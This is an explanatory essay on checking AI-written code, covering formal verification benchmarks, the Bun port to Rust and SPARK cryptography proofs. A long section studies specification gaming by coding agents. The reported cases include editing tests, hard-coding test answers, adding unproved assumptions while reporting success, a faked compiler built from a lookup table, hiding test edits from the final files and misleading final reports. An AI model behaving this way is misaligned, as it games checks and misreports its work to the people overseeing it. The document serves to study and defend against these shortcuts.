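Checking a finished formal proof is mechanical. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check the steps in order and stop at the end. Finding a formal proof is harder. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A few years later, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. A program that tries every possible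 proof in order of length will eventually find one if it exists. Otherwise the program will run forever, and nobody can tell from the wait alone whether it will ever find a proof.

Real solvers stop much sooner. They can prove an obligation, find a counterexample or fail to settle it within the time allowed. Deleting the invariant from the bill loop leaves the code as correct as before, but the verifier can no longer prove that it is correct. *TrustedCode* (2026) reports attempts that ended without a proof when a model wrote programs for the Why3 verifier. One, for the factorial function, stopped with the message "cannot prove termination", and another ran out of its ten tries when the prover timed out, but neither result shows that the code was wrong.

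Counting a verifier's failure to prove a property as a detected fault can corrupt a measurement. *Spec-Harness* discusses a score based on how many deliberately faulty variants of a program fail verification. The empty specification should score zero because it rules out nothing, but it scored 0.09 because OpenJML could not prove a range check in one variant, and this was counted as a detected fault.

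A completion gate should keep the task open whether a proof attempt ends in a counterexample or an unsettled obligation, and it should report which one occurred, just as it should report checks that never ran. A counterexample gives the agent a specific input to investigate, whereas an unsettled obligation may only need a better invariant, an intermediate step or more time. How often agents can supply the missing steps varies greatly with program size.

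### Porting Bun

Most software has no formal contract, so its completion gate has to rely on the other checks. One of the largest examples is Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 agents at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. His account is therefore not neutral, but it is unusually detailed about what went wrong.

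He chose Rust largely for its static checks. The Rust compiler rejects many memory errors, such as using memory the program has already released. These errors had caused a large share of Bun's bugs. After the first translation and a reorganisation of the code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them as a list of tasks. The agents had been told to get everything to compile, and some replaced the failing functions with *stubs*, placeholders that do none of the work. A stub can compile for the same reason that `[33, 33, 33]` passes a type check.

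Completion therefore depended on the test suite. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million comparisons. Separate agents reviewed each change and looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite had passed in continuous integration on all six platforms. Before merging, he checked that the tests had not been skipped and tried some commands by hand.

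The new code still contained at least 19 *regressions*, faults that the old version did not have. In one, an agent had left a placeholder value in the code that stores long filenames, which cut the limit from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit the new limit. Another arose because Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, while Rust's `debug_assert!` and any code inside it are removed from the version that users install. One such line contained a call that the development server needed, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke for users. The compiler accepted both mistakes. The 1.39 million comparisons don't justify a $3/n$ bound either, because people chose the cases instead of drawing them at random from real use.

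Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, makes a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough for a million new lines. He also disputes Sumner's statement that the team was fuzzing the old version. Kelley has a quarrel with Sumner, but his question is a good one. Passing the suite shows that the new code meets the same expectations as the old code wherever someone wrote a test. That is decent evidence that the translation is faithful, but much weaker evidence that Bun is free of bugs.

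According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics say that the developers adjusted some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits. There would have been less room for dispute if the test runner had restored its own copies of the tests.

The compiler's guarantees also have a gap, because Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations whose memory safety the compiler can't check. A mistake in an unsafe block can cause memory errors in code that passed every check, so every such block belongs to the trusted base. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. Its first recommendation was to fix functions that were labelled safe but weren't.

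Bun's team now runs part of the code under Miri, a tool that detects such errors while a program runs. According to Rust's documentation, an error found by Miri shows that the code is unsound, but a clean run may only mean that the tests didn't include an input that triggers an error.

Sumner was confident enough to merge the port in May but not to release it. By July, the team had added 11 rounds of security review by Claude and continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code. The fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests. Claude Code had been using the port since 17 June. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release on 20 August.

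## How much real software can agents prove correct?

A formal proof could answer Kelley's objection to the Bun port, because it covers inputs that nobody thought to test. But it needs a formal specification, and Bun has none. Researchers have therefore mostly measured agents on much smaller programs that have one. Success rates on short functions have risen very quickly. Larger systems are harder, and a proof about one often covers only a small part of what it should do.

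### Short functions

*A Benchmark for Vericoding*, by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, defines *vericoding* as generating formally verified code from a formal specification, in contrast to vibe coding, which starts from a description in ordinary language. The benchmark, released in September 2025, has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which adds formal verification to Rust.

For each task, the model receives a specification and the definitions used in it, and must write the code and a formal proof that the code meets the specification. One task defines how a list of bits represents a number. The model has to write a function that adds two such lists, then prove that the result always represents the sum. If the verifier rejects an answer, the model receives the errors and tries again, with up to five attempts in total for most tasks.

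Nine models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best individual scores were 67.5% in Dafny, by Claude Opus 4.1, and 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean, both by GPT-5. The researchers inspected a sample of the successful answers and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In those cases the proof was valid, but the model had solved a different task from the one intended.

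The gap between languages remains when the tasks are the same. On the 172 tasks that exist in all three languages, the models together solved 95.9% in Dafny, 77.9% in Verus and 44.2% in Lean. Dafny passes its proof obligations to an automatic solver and treats whole numbers as having no upper limit. Verus also uses a solver, but Rust's numbers have a fixed size, so the model must also prove that no calculation overflows. Verus is also newer, so models have fewer examples to learn from. In Lean, the model has to find more of the proof steps itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have learned Lean mostly from mathematics rather than from programs. They add that a person writing Lean constantly sees what is left to prove, whereas their models saw this only five times per task.

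Much of the low score in Lean came from the test conditions, including the number of attempts allowed. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. Under nearly the original conditions, with five attempts and no reasoning before the answer, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 had solved on the same tasks. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of existing mathematics, it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50.

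This also affects how many retries a completion gate should allow. On the 62 hardest tasks, which involve arithmetic on very large numbers, GPT-5.4 solved 20 within 20 calls and 54 within 50. With a limit of 20 calls, a person would have received 34 tasks that the agent could finish. More calls don't make up for a weaker model, though, and GPT-5.4-mini solved only 17.7% of those 62 tasks. Yao also warns that some of the tasks may have been in GPT-5.4's training data.

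Yao proposed having a parent agent send subagents down different lines of proof, so that one bad idea could not use up the whole budget. The best version solved 88.2% within 50 calls, less than the plain loop. It was slightly ahead on the hardest tasks at first, but Yao thinks the parent's decisions interrupted the sustained work these tasks need. In an earlier version, new subagents also wasted effort repeating library searches. They made 8.1 searches per submitted proof, compared with 0.8 for subagents that resumed earlier work.

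### Should coding benchmarks require proofs?

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a position paper mainly by Stanford researchers, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue that tests can no longer tell good coding models apart. Many models now pass nearly all the tests in popular benchmarks, and better tests keep exposing faults in answers that had passed. When researchers extended the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, about a third of the previously accepted solutions failed. Adding more tests helps, but any finite set leaves some inputs unchecked. The team also worries that models trained to score well on tests will learn to write code that passes them without learning to prove anything about that code.

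To measure the gap, the team gave two models the 189 tasks of Verina, a Lean benchmark that is also part of Yao's set. Each model received a function's signature, precondition and postcondition, and wrote the function. If the function passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, the model had another 50 to prove the function wrong by finding an input on which it violated the specification.

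| Model and benchmark | Tasks | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 189 | 142 | 29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 189 | 136 | 35 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 153 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 153 | 44 | 1 | 0 |

The best reply to the paper, based on the last column, is that the experiment measured how well two models could write formal proofs, not how often tests accept faulty code. Of 382 programs that passed the tests, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the rest were probably correct too.

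Yao's results strengthen this reply, because GPT-5.4 produced code with an accepted proof for 96.3% of the same Verina tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GPT-5.4 is newer, could search the library and could rewrite a function to make it easier to prove, whereas the Stanford team fixed the code before the proof attempts began. Still, the gap on these tasks seems to have come mostly from the limits of the models and the set-up. The team expected this objection and answers that the gap would return with larger programs. The argument that finite tests miss inputs also still holds, and better provers make it more practical to act on.

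As evidence that tests miss real faults, the team used six bugs from widely used Python libraries. One was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that lists the *derangements* of a list, the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. This makes no difference for a sorted list, but given `[1, 0]`, the function accepted `[1, 0]` as a derangement, and the library's tests still passed. A one-line Lean condition requiring every position to differ distinguishes the faulty version from the corrected one.

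This is less convincing than it looks, because the team wrote each condition from a report of the bug and selected the six from about twenty attempts. Anyone who knew to write that condition could also have added a test with an unsorted list. The condition also allows code that rejects every candidate. But a condition covers every list, including ones that would trigger a future bug, and is only one line for a reviewer to read. The team wants benchmarks to keep their tests and add tasks that require formal proofs.

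### Correct but slow

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on harder problems. Its system repeatedly proposes a Dafny program, runs the verifier and uses the errors to repair the program, while keeping notes on earlier attempts. On DafnyBench, an older benchmark, the agent receives a finished program and its specification and only has to restore the missing invariants and other hints for the verifier. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny succeeded on 92.7% of 782 DafnyBench programs.

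The team's new benchmark has 250 problems from programming competitions. For each one, the agent gets a description in words and a formal specification, and must write both the program and the proof. AxDafny solved 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. AxDafny's success rate fell from 75% on easy problems to 28% on hard ones.

The team then converted the verified answers to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's own tests. Only 38 of 127 passed. The rest ran out of time or memory, but none gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limits on time or memory, so the agents could choose slow methods that were easier to prove. Dafny's conversion to Python also slows programs down, so the agents' choices don't explain all of the failures.

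One remedy is to prove a simple version first and speed it up afterwards. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a faster version of an existing Lean function and prove that it returns the same result as the original for every input. The old code serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a new one. In results from October 2026, agents managed this for 156 of Verina's 189 reference functions. The median speed-up was only about 12%, but some rewrites were far more ambitious. One replaced a search that tried every combination with a method that stores and reuses partial results.

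The team also translated 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. Agents produced 92 proved rewrites, which sped up 47 of 51 typical uses. Each rewrite is proved to behave the same as the old function, so it keeps any bugs the old function had. The proofs apply only to the Lean translations, and the evidence that these match the original programs comes from tests. The method does not cover reading files or communicating over a network, because Lean does not define what those operations do.

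### From functions to systems

Proving many functions correct does not automatically prove the whole system correct. Suppose a bank's software has functions for opening accounts and moving money. An agent can prove that a new account starts at zero by looking at only a few lines, but to prove that no sequence of transfers creates money, it needs an invariant that every function preserves. If the agent later rewrites one of those functions, it may break the invariant and every proof that relied on it.

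*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured this difficulty with 43 Lean projects based on real repositories, containing 2,705 specifications in total. For each project, the agent receives the data types, function signatures and specifications, and has 90 minutes to write every function and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. In ten projects, no model proved every specification, even when the agents received finished code and only had to prove it correct.

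The average project has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would complete a project of that size about once in 5,000 attempts. GPT-5.5 did far better because its failures were concentrated in a few projects. Nine of its 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left, typically because those specifications all depended on the same few invariants that the agent had not found.

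Helper theorems made up most of the proof text in completed projects, and nearly all of those projects reused at least one helper across several specifications. *Vero* compared the proofs from one GPT-5.5 run with other runs' success rates on the same specifications. When writing both code and proof, the other runs succeeded about 84% of the time where GPT-5.5 had needed no helper, and about half the time where it had built a chain of four or more. Agents also tended to settle on their code early and keep working on the proofs, even when changing the code might have made a stuck proof easier.

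These projects are also small for repositories. GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. Bun was thousands of times longer. Much real software also needs to run several processes at once, but hardly any programs in the benchmark do.

### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) covers much more code by proving less about most of it. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write encryption routines, a messaging client and code for secure network connections. The collection, described in July, has 77,700 lines of Ada, mostly in SPARK, a part of the language designed for formal verification. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, relies on automatic solvers, as Dafny does.

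The agent starts from a published standard or a description in words. It writes tests, then contracts, then the code and its loop invariants, and runs both the tests and GNATprove. For each unproved obligation, it decides whether the cause is a real bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver. It tries simple repairs, such as a narrower type, before giving the solver more time. After each project, it adds what it learned to an instruction file for the next one.

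The supervisor chose between the agent's proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs during this work. The solvers could not prove two obligations, so the agent proved them in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Halfway through, Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality.

GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. About a tenth of them, 5,039, belong to a human-written hash map, a structure for storing and looking up data. For most of the agents' code, the proofs establish only that the program has no *run-time errors*, such as reading outside an array or using a value before setting it, not that it computes the right thing.

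| Software | What the formal proof establishes | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 (hashing), AES (encryption), X25519 (key exchange) | correct results | published test values |
| Ed25519 (signatures) | no run-time errors | published test values |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM, XMSS and LMS/HSS (designed to resist quantum computers) | no run-time errors; for LMS/HSS, also that a new key's signature verifies | published test values |
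| TLS 1.3 with the messaging client, IKEv2, SSH (secure connections) | no run-time errors | connections to independent software |
| Certificate authority | correct parsing; elsewhere, no run-time errors | unit tests and use with TLS |
| Hash map (written by a person) | correct results | unit tests |

To prove that code gives correct results, GNATprove checks it against a mathematical model that exists only for the proof. Such models were feasible for the routines with simpler mathematics. None of the connection software has a formal proof that it follows its standard or keeps its messages secret.

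Philipp reports that ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and a prototype of SSH together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. The claim that agents reduce working time by a factor of 20 to 40 comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable version, while the agent's version took about six hours of supervision. The factor is 40 on those figures, and about 20 if review and work on the instruction file are included. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It involves one developer and one program, and both versions were proved only to be free of run-time errors, so it doesn't show how much time agents would save in formally proving that a program's results are correct.

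### What the proofs missed

Two programs had serious faults even though GNATprove had proved every obligation. In SSH, both sides compute session keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. Writing ∥ for "followed by", the standard requires the first line below, but the agent wrote the second:

$$\text{HASH}(K \parallel H \parallel X \parallel \text{session\_id})$$

$$\text{HASH}(K \parallel X \parallel H \parallel \text{session\_id})$$

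When the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the opening exchange still worked because it depends on $H$ but not on the session keys. The first encrypted message then failed. Testing the program only against itself would probably have missed the fault, since both ends would have made the same mistake.

The FrodoKEM fault was in a routine that packs a message into a list of numbers. It always put two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. That version passed its published test values, but the larger versions failed theirs, which exposed the fault.

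Both faults were in code that GNATprove had checked only for run-time errors, so the proofs didn't cover whether the results were correct. A proof of correct results would have caught both faults if its specification matched the standard. But an agent that misreads the standard can repeat the mistake in the specification. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a verifier can read, so that the agent doesn't have to write its own.

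The agent also avoided proving some obligations. In the first version of ML-KEM, it could not prove several, so it added `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and forbade it in the instruction file. The agent later used `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code from verification in many places. Philipp did not ban that setting automatically because some code, such as network access, needs it, so a person still has to check each exclusion. AxDafny checks for the simpler cases automatically and rejects any answer that contains one of Dafny's commands for skipping a proof.

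### The trusted base

Even without such evasions, the proofs mean what they should only if the trusted base is sound. For Philipp's collection, this requires several things:

- The specification has to match the standard. The agent wrote it, and a person reviewed it.
- The code outside SPARK has to work. It includes the source of random numbers, which encryption keys depend on. GNATprove checks that other code calls it correctly but never examines the inside.
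- The compiler has to translate correctly. GNATprove reasons about the source code, but computers run the machine code that the compiler makes from it, and nobody has formally verified this compiler.
- The tools, the published test values and the generated tests have to be sound. Philipp did not audit the tests separately, although the agent wrote them.
- The running time must not reveal secrets. An encryption routine can return the right answer and still leak its key through how long it takes. Philipp tested some routines for this with two tools, but did not prove it.

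Lean's small kernel would leave less proof software to trust, but the specification and the code outside the proof would still need review. A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, can remove most of the risk of translation errors, but its users then have to trust the compiler's specification.

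## How do agents pass checks without doing the work?

When Philipp's agent could not prove several obligations in its encryption code, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. This is *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of a check without achieving its purpose. Researchers also call it reward hacking or cheating. The problem is older than language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a program from 1998 that evolved ways to land a simulated aircraft. It got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed and became zero.

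### Why passing becomes the goal

An agent that works until a check passes can stop at any program that passes, whether or not it is correct. The correct function passes the example test of splitting 100 cents among four people, but so do the one that loses the remainder and a single line that always returns `[25, 25, 25, 25]`. However many tests there are, countless programs match the specification on the tested inputs and differ from it elsewhere.

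Some invented numbers show what this does to a loop. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a correct program and a 10% chance of producing a wrong one that passes anyway. After one attempt, 10% of tasks are false completions. With up to 20 independent attempts, the gate closes 96% of tasks, and 64% of all tasks are false completions. If the two chances are $a$ and $b$, the share of closed tasks that are wrong is

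$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

however many attempts the agent gets. A larger retry budget closes more tasks without making a closed task any more trustworthy. Only a better agent or a stronger check does that. Real attempts aren't independent, of course. Error messages help the agent repair genuine faults, which raises $a$, but they also tell it what the tests expect, which can raise $b$.

The same thing happens on a larger scale during training. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely, but *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that high scores do not always reflect the work users wanted. If the score comes from tests, training can reward shortcuts as well as real solutions.

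### The evaluation gap

*Held-out tests*, which the builder never sees, give a way to measure the problem. The *evaluation gap* is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out ones:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

If the agent can see 20 tests, all with bills that divide evenly, the function that drops the remainder passes every one. The held-out tests use 100 random bills, each split among one to ten people. About 71 of them leave a remainder, so the function passes only about 29. The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates is about 100% − 29%, or 71 percentage points.

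The programmer in this example made an honest mistake by forgetting about remainders. An agent that had stored the 20 answers would fail nearly all of the held-out tests, for a gap close to 100 points, but a large gap can come from an honest mistake as well as from a shortcut. A gap of zero wouldn't show that the code is right, because both sets of tests could miss the same fault.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both in the same query. The specification requires the combinations to work, so a correct program passes both sets.

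Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests almost everywhere, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores (exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs) grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. However, code size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap ($R^2 = 0.21$).

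In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex faked a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that chose between candidates used only the visible score, so it kept the lookup program.

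Zhao and colleagues found that agents rarely exploited the tests deliberately. More often, agents built features that worked alone but failed together, like a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The paper calls the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, which seems too strong. Held-out tests that combine features are also harder, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. A completion gate that accepts either a deliberate exploit or a program whose features fail together has let through a false completion, but the two problems need different remedies. Showing the agent tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

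### Tests that no honest program can pass

To isolate shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues altered existing tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected value, for example from 2 to 3. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted another. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut.

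On one-off tasks based on real repositories, GPT-5 passed 76% and o3, an older OpenAI model, passed 39%. On short programming problems with the same kind of change, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. The agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They special-cased the test inputs, returning the expected answer only for those.
- They recorded extra information, such as the number of calls, to give different answers to the same question.
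- They changed what "equal" means. For a test that required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects equal any string.

The team then changed the agents' working conditions on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | short problems | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% | |
| Stricter prompt | repositories | 66% → 54% | | 55% → 50% |
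| A way to flag the task to a person | repositories | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | much smaller effect |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from reading the test inputs and writing code that special-cases them.

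### What newer models do

These rates are from October 2025, and newer models with very different records have since replaced the ones tested. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small Python tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 runs each. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 100%.

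Only 27 of the 467 cheating runs involved an edit to the test file, so protecting the tests would have stopped few of them. In one task, a test wrongly expected 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol made its function return 210 for that input and told the user that it preserved the tests' "calibration expectation".

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) got a very different result for one of the same models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 90 runs (43%) on short one-off problems from *ImpossibleBench*, compared with 5 of 90 for Opus 5.5. These problems were harder than Ozer and Nti's, and a run ended as soon as a submission passed, whereas Ozer and Nti's agents submitted a report with their code. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Sonnet 5.5's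 cheating rate suggests that this conclusion was premature.

Limiting retries would not have prevented much of this cheating. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs that Ghosh analysed, the agent wrote the special case before it had run a single test, and consecutive failures did not predict cheating. Failure does seem to increase cheating in other models. When Ozer and Nti told agents that they had failed repeatedly, cheating among GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek rose from 68% to 86%, although this comparison was exploratory.

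Phan and colleagues object that a contradictory test can make an agent think the task is broken and try to repair it. This is a fair criticism, because in a real project the test may be right and the description out of date. Ozer and Nti's prompt told agents to follow the specification but also said that the team would accept the task when all tests passed. When the researchers added an instruction to put the specification first, leave the bad test failing and report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. In much of the original cheating, the agents were therefore choosing between two conflicting instructions.

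The unclear prompt does not excuse what the agents reported, though. They recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating runs, but only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. Kimi K3 explained it clearly in 70 of 83 cases and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. Ghosh found that Sonnet and Opus never mentioned their special cases during the work, but every cheating agent admitted them when asked for a final report.

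*CheatBench* avoids the objection by using tasks that appear solvable and leaving a way to cheat. In its software tasks, the repository's history contains the finished fix, and an agent cheats if it looks for that fix. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol did this in none of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 10% and Kimi K3 in 53%. The three models that never cheated on the software tasks did cheat on other kinds of work. Averaged over ten kinds, including mathematics and board games, their cheating rates were 11% for Opus 5.5, 47% for Astra and 72% for Sol. Phan and colleagues warn that a low rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

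Developers' own tests need the same caution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while Astra never did. However, Astra's 47% on *CheatBench* shows that this improvement is weak evidence about other kinds of shortcut.

### One model, three measurements

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable an agent is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy the task did not allow.

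| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The first treatment, METR's standard method, assumes that the model would have failed without the shortcut. The last assumes that a shortcut is as good as a solution. Discarding the runs left no data for several long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and adds that prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats.

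The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs of the same model. A software team has the same problem if it compares agents by how many tasks its own gate has closed. If the team never looks for shortcuts, it is in effect using the method in the last row.

### Gaming a proof checker

Formal proofs prevent the most common shortcut, which is writing a function that works only for the visible inputs. Such a function can't meet a contract that covers every input. But an agent can still pass a verifier without proving what the user wanted.

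When the check is a formal proof, an agent can leave statements unproved, using Rocq's `Admitted`, SPARK's `pragma Assume` or Dafny's `{:axiom}`. It can also exclude code from verification, using Dafny's `{:verify false}`, or prove a specification so weak that almost any program satisfies it.

A weak specification is the hardest of these to detect, because every step of the formal proof is valid. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that a single "verified" label hides, and call them failure surfaces:

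- **Acceptance:** did the verifier accept the program?
- **Binding:** does the program's postcondition refer to the separate specification?
- **Fidelity:** does that specification express what the user wanted?

Suppose the user wants a function that returns the largest number in a list. The specification may define "largest" correctly, but if the function's postcondition never uses that definition, the verifier doesn't check it. This is a failure of binding. In a failure of fidelity, the postcondition does use the definition, but the definition is too weak. If it only requires the result to be zero or more, a function that always returns 0 passes, even for the list `[5, 3, 7]`.

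The system that the team reproduced fails at binding, and most of its programs had no postcondition. Dafny accepted nearly all of the programs on the first set of tasks, but only 1.9% of those accepted were bound to a specification, compared with 2.7% and 2.3% on two other sets. The binding check looks only for a reference to a specification, so it also rejects good conditions written directly into the function. Those rejections can't explain much of the result on the first set, where only 3.4% of the accepted programs had a postcondition and failed the check.

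The agent omitted the postcondition because it copied an example in its prompt that lacked one, not because it intended to deceive anyone. Vempaty and colleagues blame the measure rather than the system, because Dafny can accept any number of programs written from such a prompt without having a general postcondition to prove.

The team's own system enforces binding, so when its verified programs fail hidden tests, the likely problem is fidelity, though some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests. A more direct check of fidelity turns the contract into a small program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed this check and a comparison of their preconditions with the intended ones. All 1,316 gave the right answers in the hidden tests, but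 for most of them the formal proof established something different from what the task required.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Each of these shortcuts has a countermeasure, but none of them is free:

| How the agent passes | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or deletes tests | The runner restores its own copies | A person has to correct tests that really are wrong |
| Special-cases the visible inputs | Held-out tests | Someone has to write them, and the agent gets less feedback |
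| Redefines "equal" or counts calls | The runner starts a new process for each test and compares plain data | Slower tests, and extra work for complex outputs |
| Builds features that fail together | Tests that combine features | More tests to write, with mixed results |
| Fits its code to a wrong test | A stated priority and a way to flag the task | The agent may give up on tasks it could finish |
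| Assumes statements or excludes code | The gate rejects these commands or lists them for review | A person has to judge the legitimate uses |
| Omits the postcondition | The gate requires a reference to the specification | It rejects some good contracts |
| Proves a weak specification | Tests of the specification with right and wrong answers | Someone has to supply reliable examples |

The easiest measure is to add a sentence to the prompt. When Ghosh added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass", Sonnet's cheating fell from 22 of 60 tasks to one. "This session is recorded" reduced it to six. Neither sentence measurably hurt performance on the 30 solvable tasks, although a test that small could miss a modest drop. But a prompt doesn't prevent cheating. Phan and colleagues found that reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often helped but did not reliably stop agents, and Gemini 3.8 Flash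 cheated more when told to submit its own work.

A second model can check the code for special cases. In Ghosh's experiments, such a reviewer caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules caught only 27 cheats. Those programs were single functions. But when Zhong and colleagues tried reviewers on their repository tasks, older models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheats. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had made its code prefer an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and the reviewer accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

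A reviewer should also see the log of the agent's commands. Ghosh found that in three runs Sonnet replaced the impossible test with one that always passed, ran the tests, and then restored the original, so the final files showed no trace of the edit.

Held-out tests are the most direct defence against special-casing, but they work only as long as the agent learns little from them. An agent may also attack the systems that run its checks, so the tests and their answers should be kept on a machine it can't reach. Even then, a gate that returns full error messages reveals the inputs and expected answers one failure at a time, so after a few rounds the agent can special-case the held-out tests too.

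The gate can instead report only which feature failed, or it can run the held-out tests once, after the visible tests pass, and send any failure to a person. Either way, an honest agent has less information to fix a real bug, and the team has to write new held-out tests whenever the old ones leak.

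## Who decides what the checks should demand?

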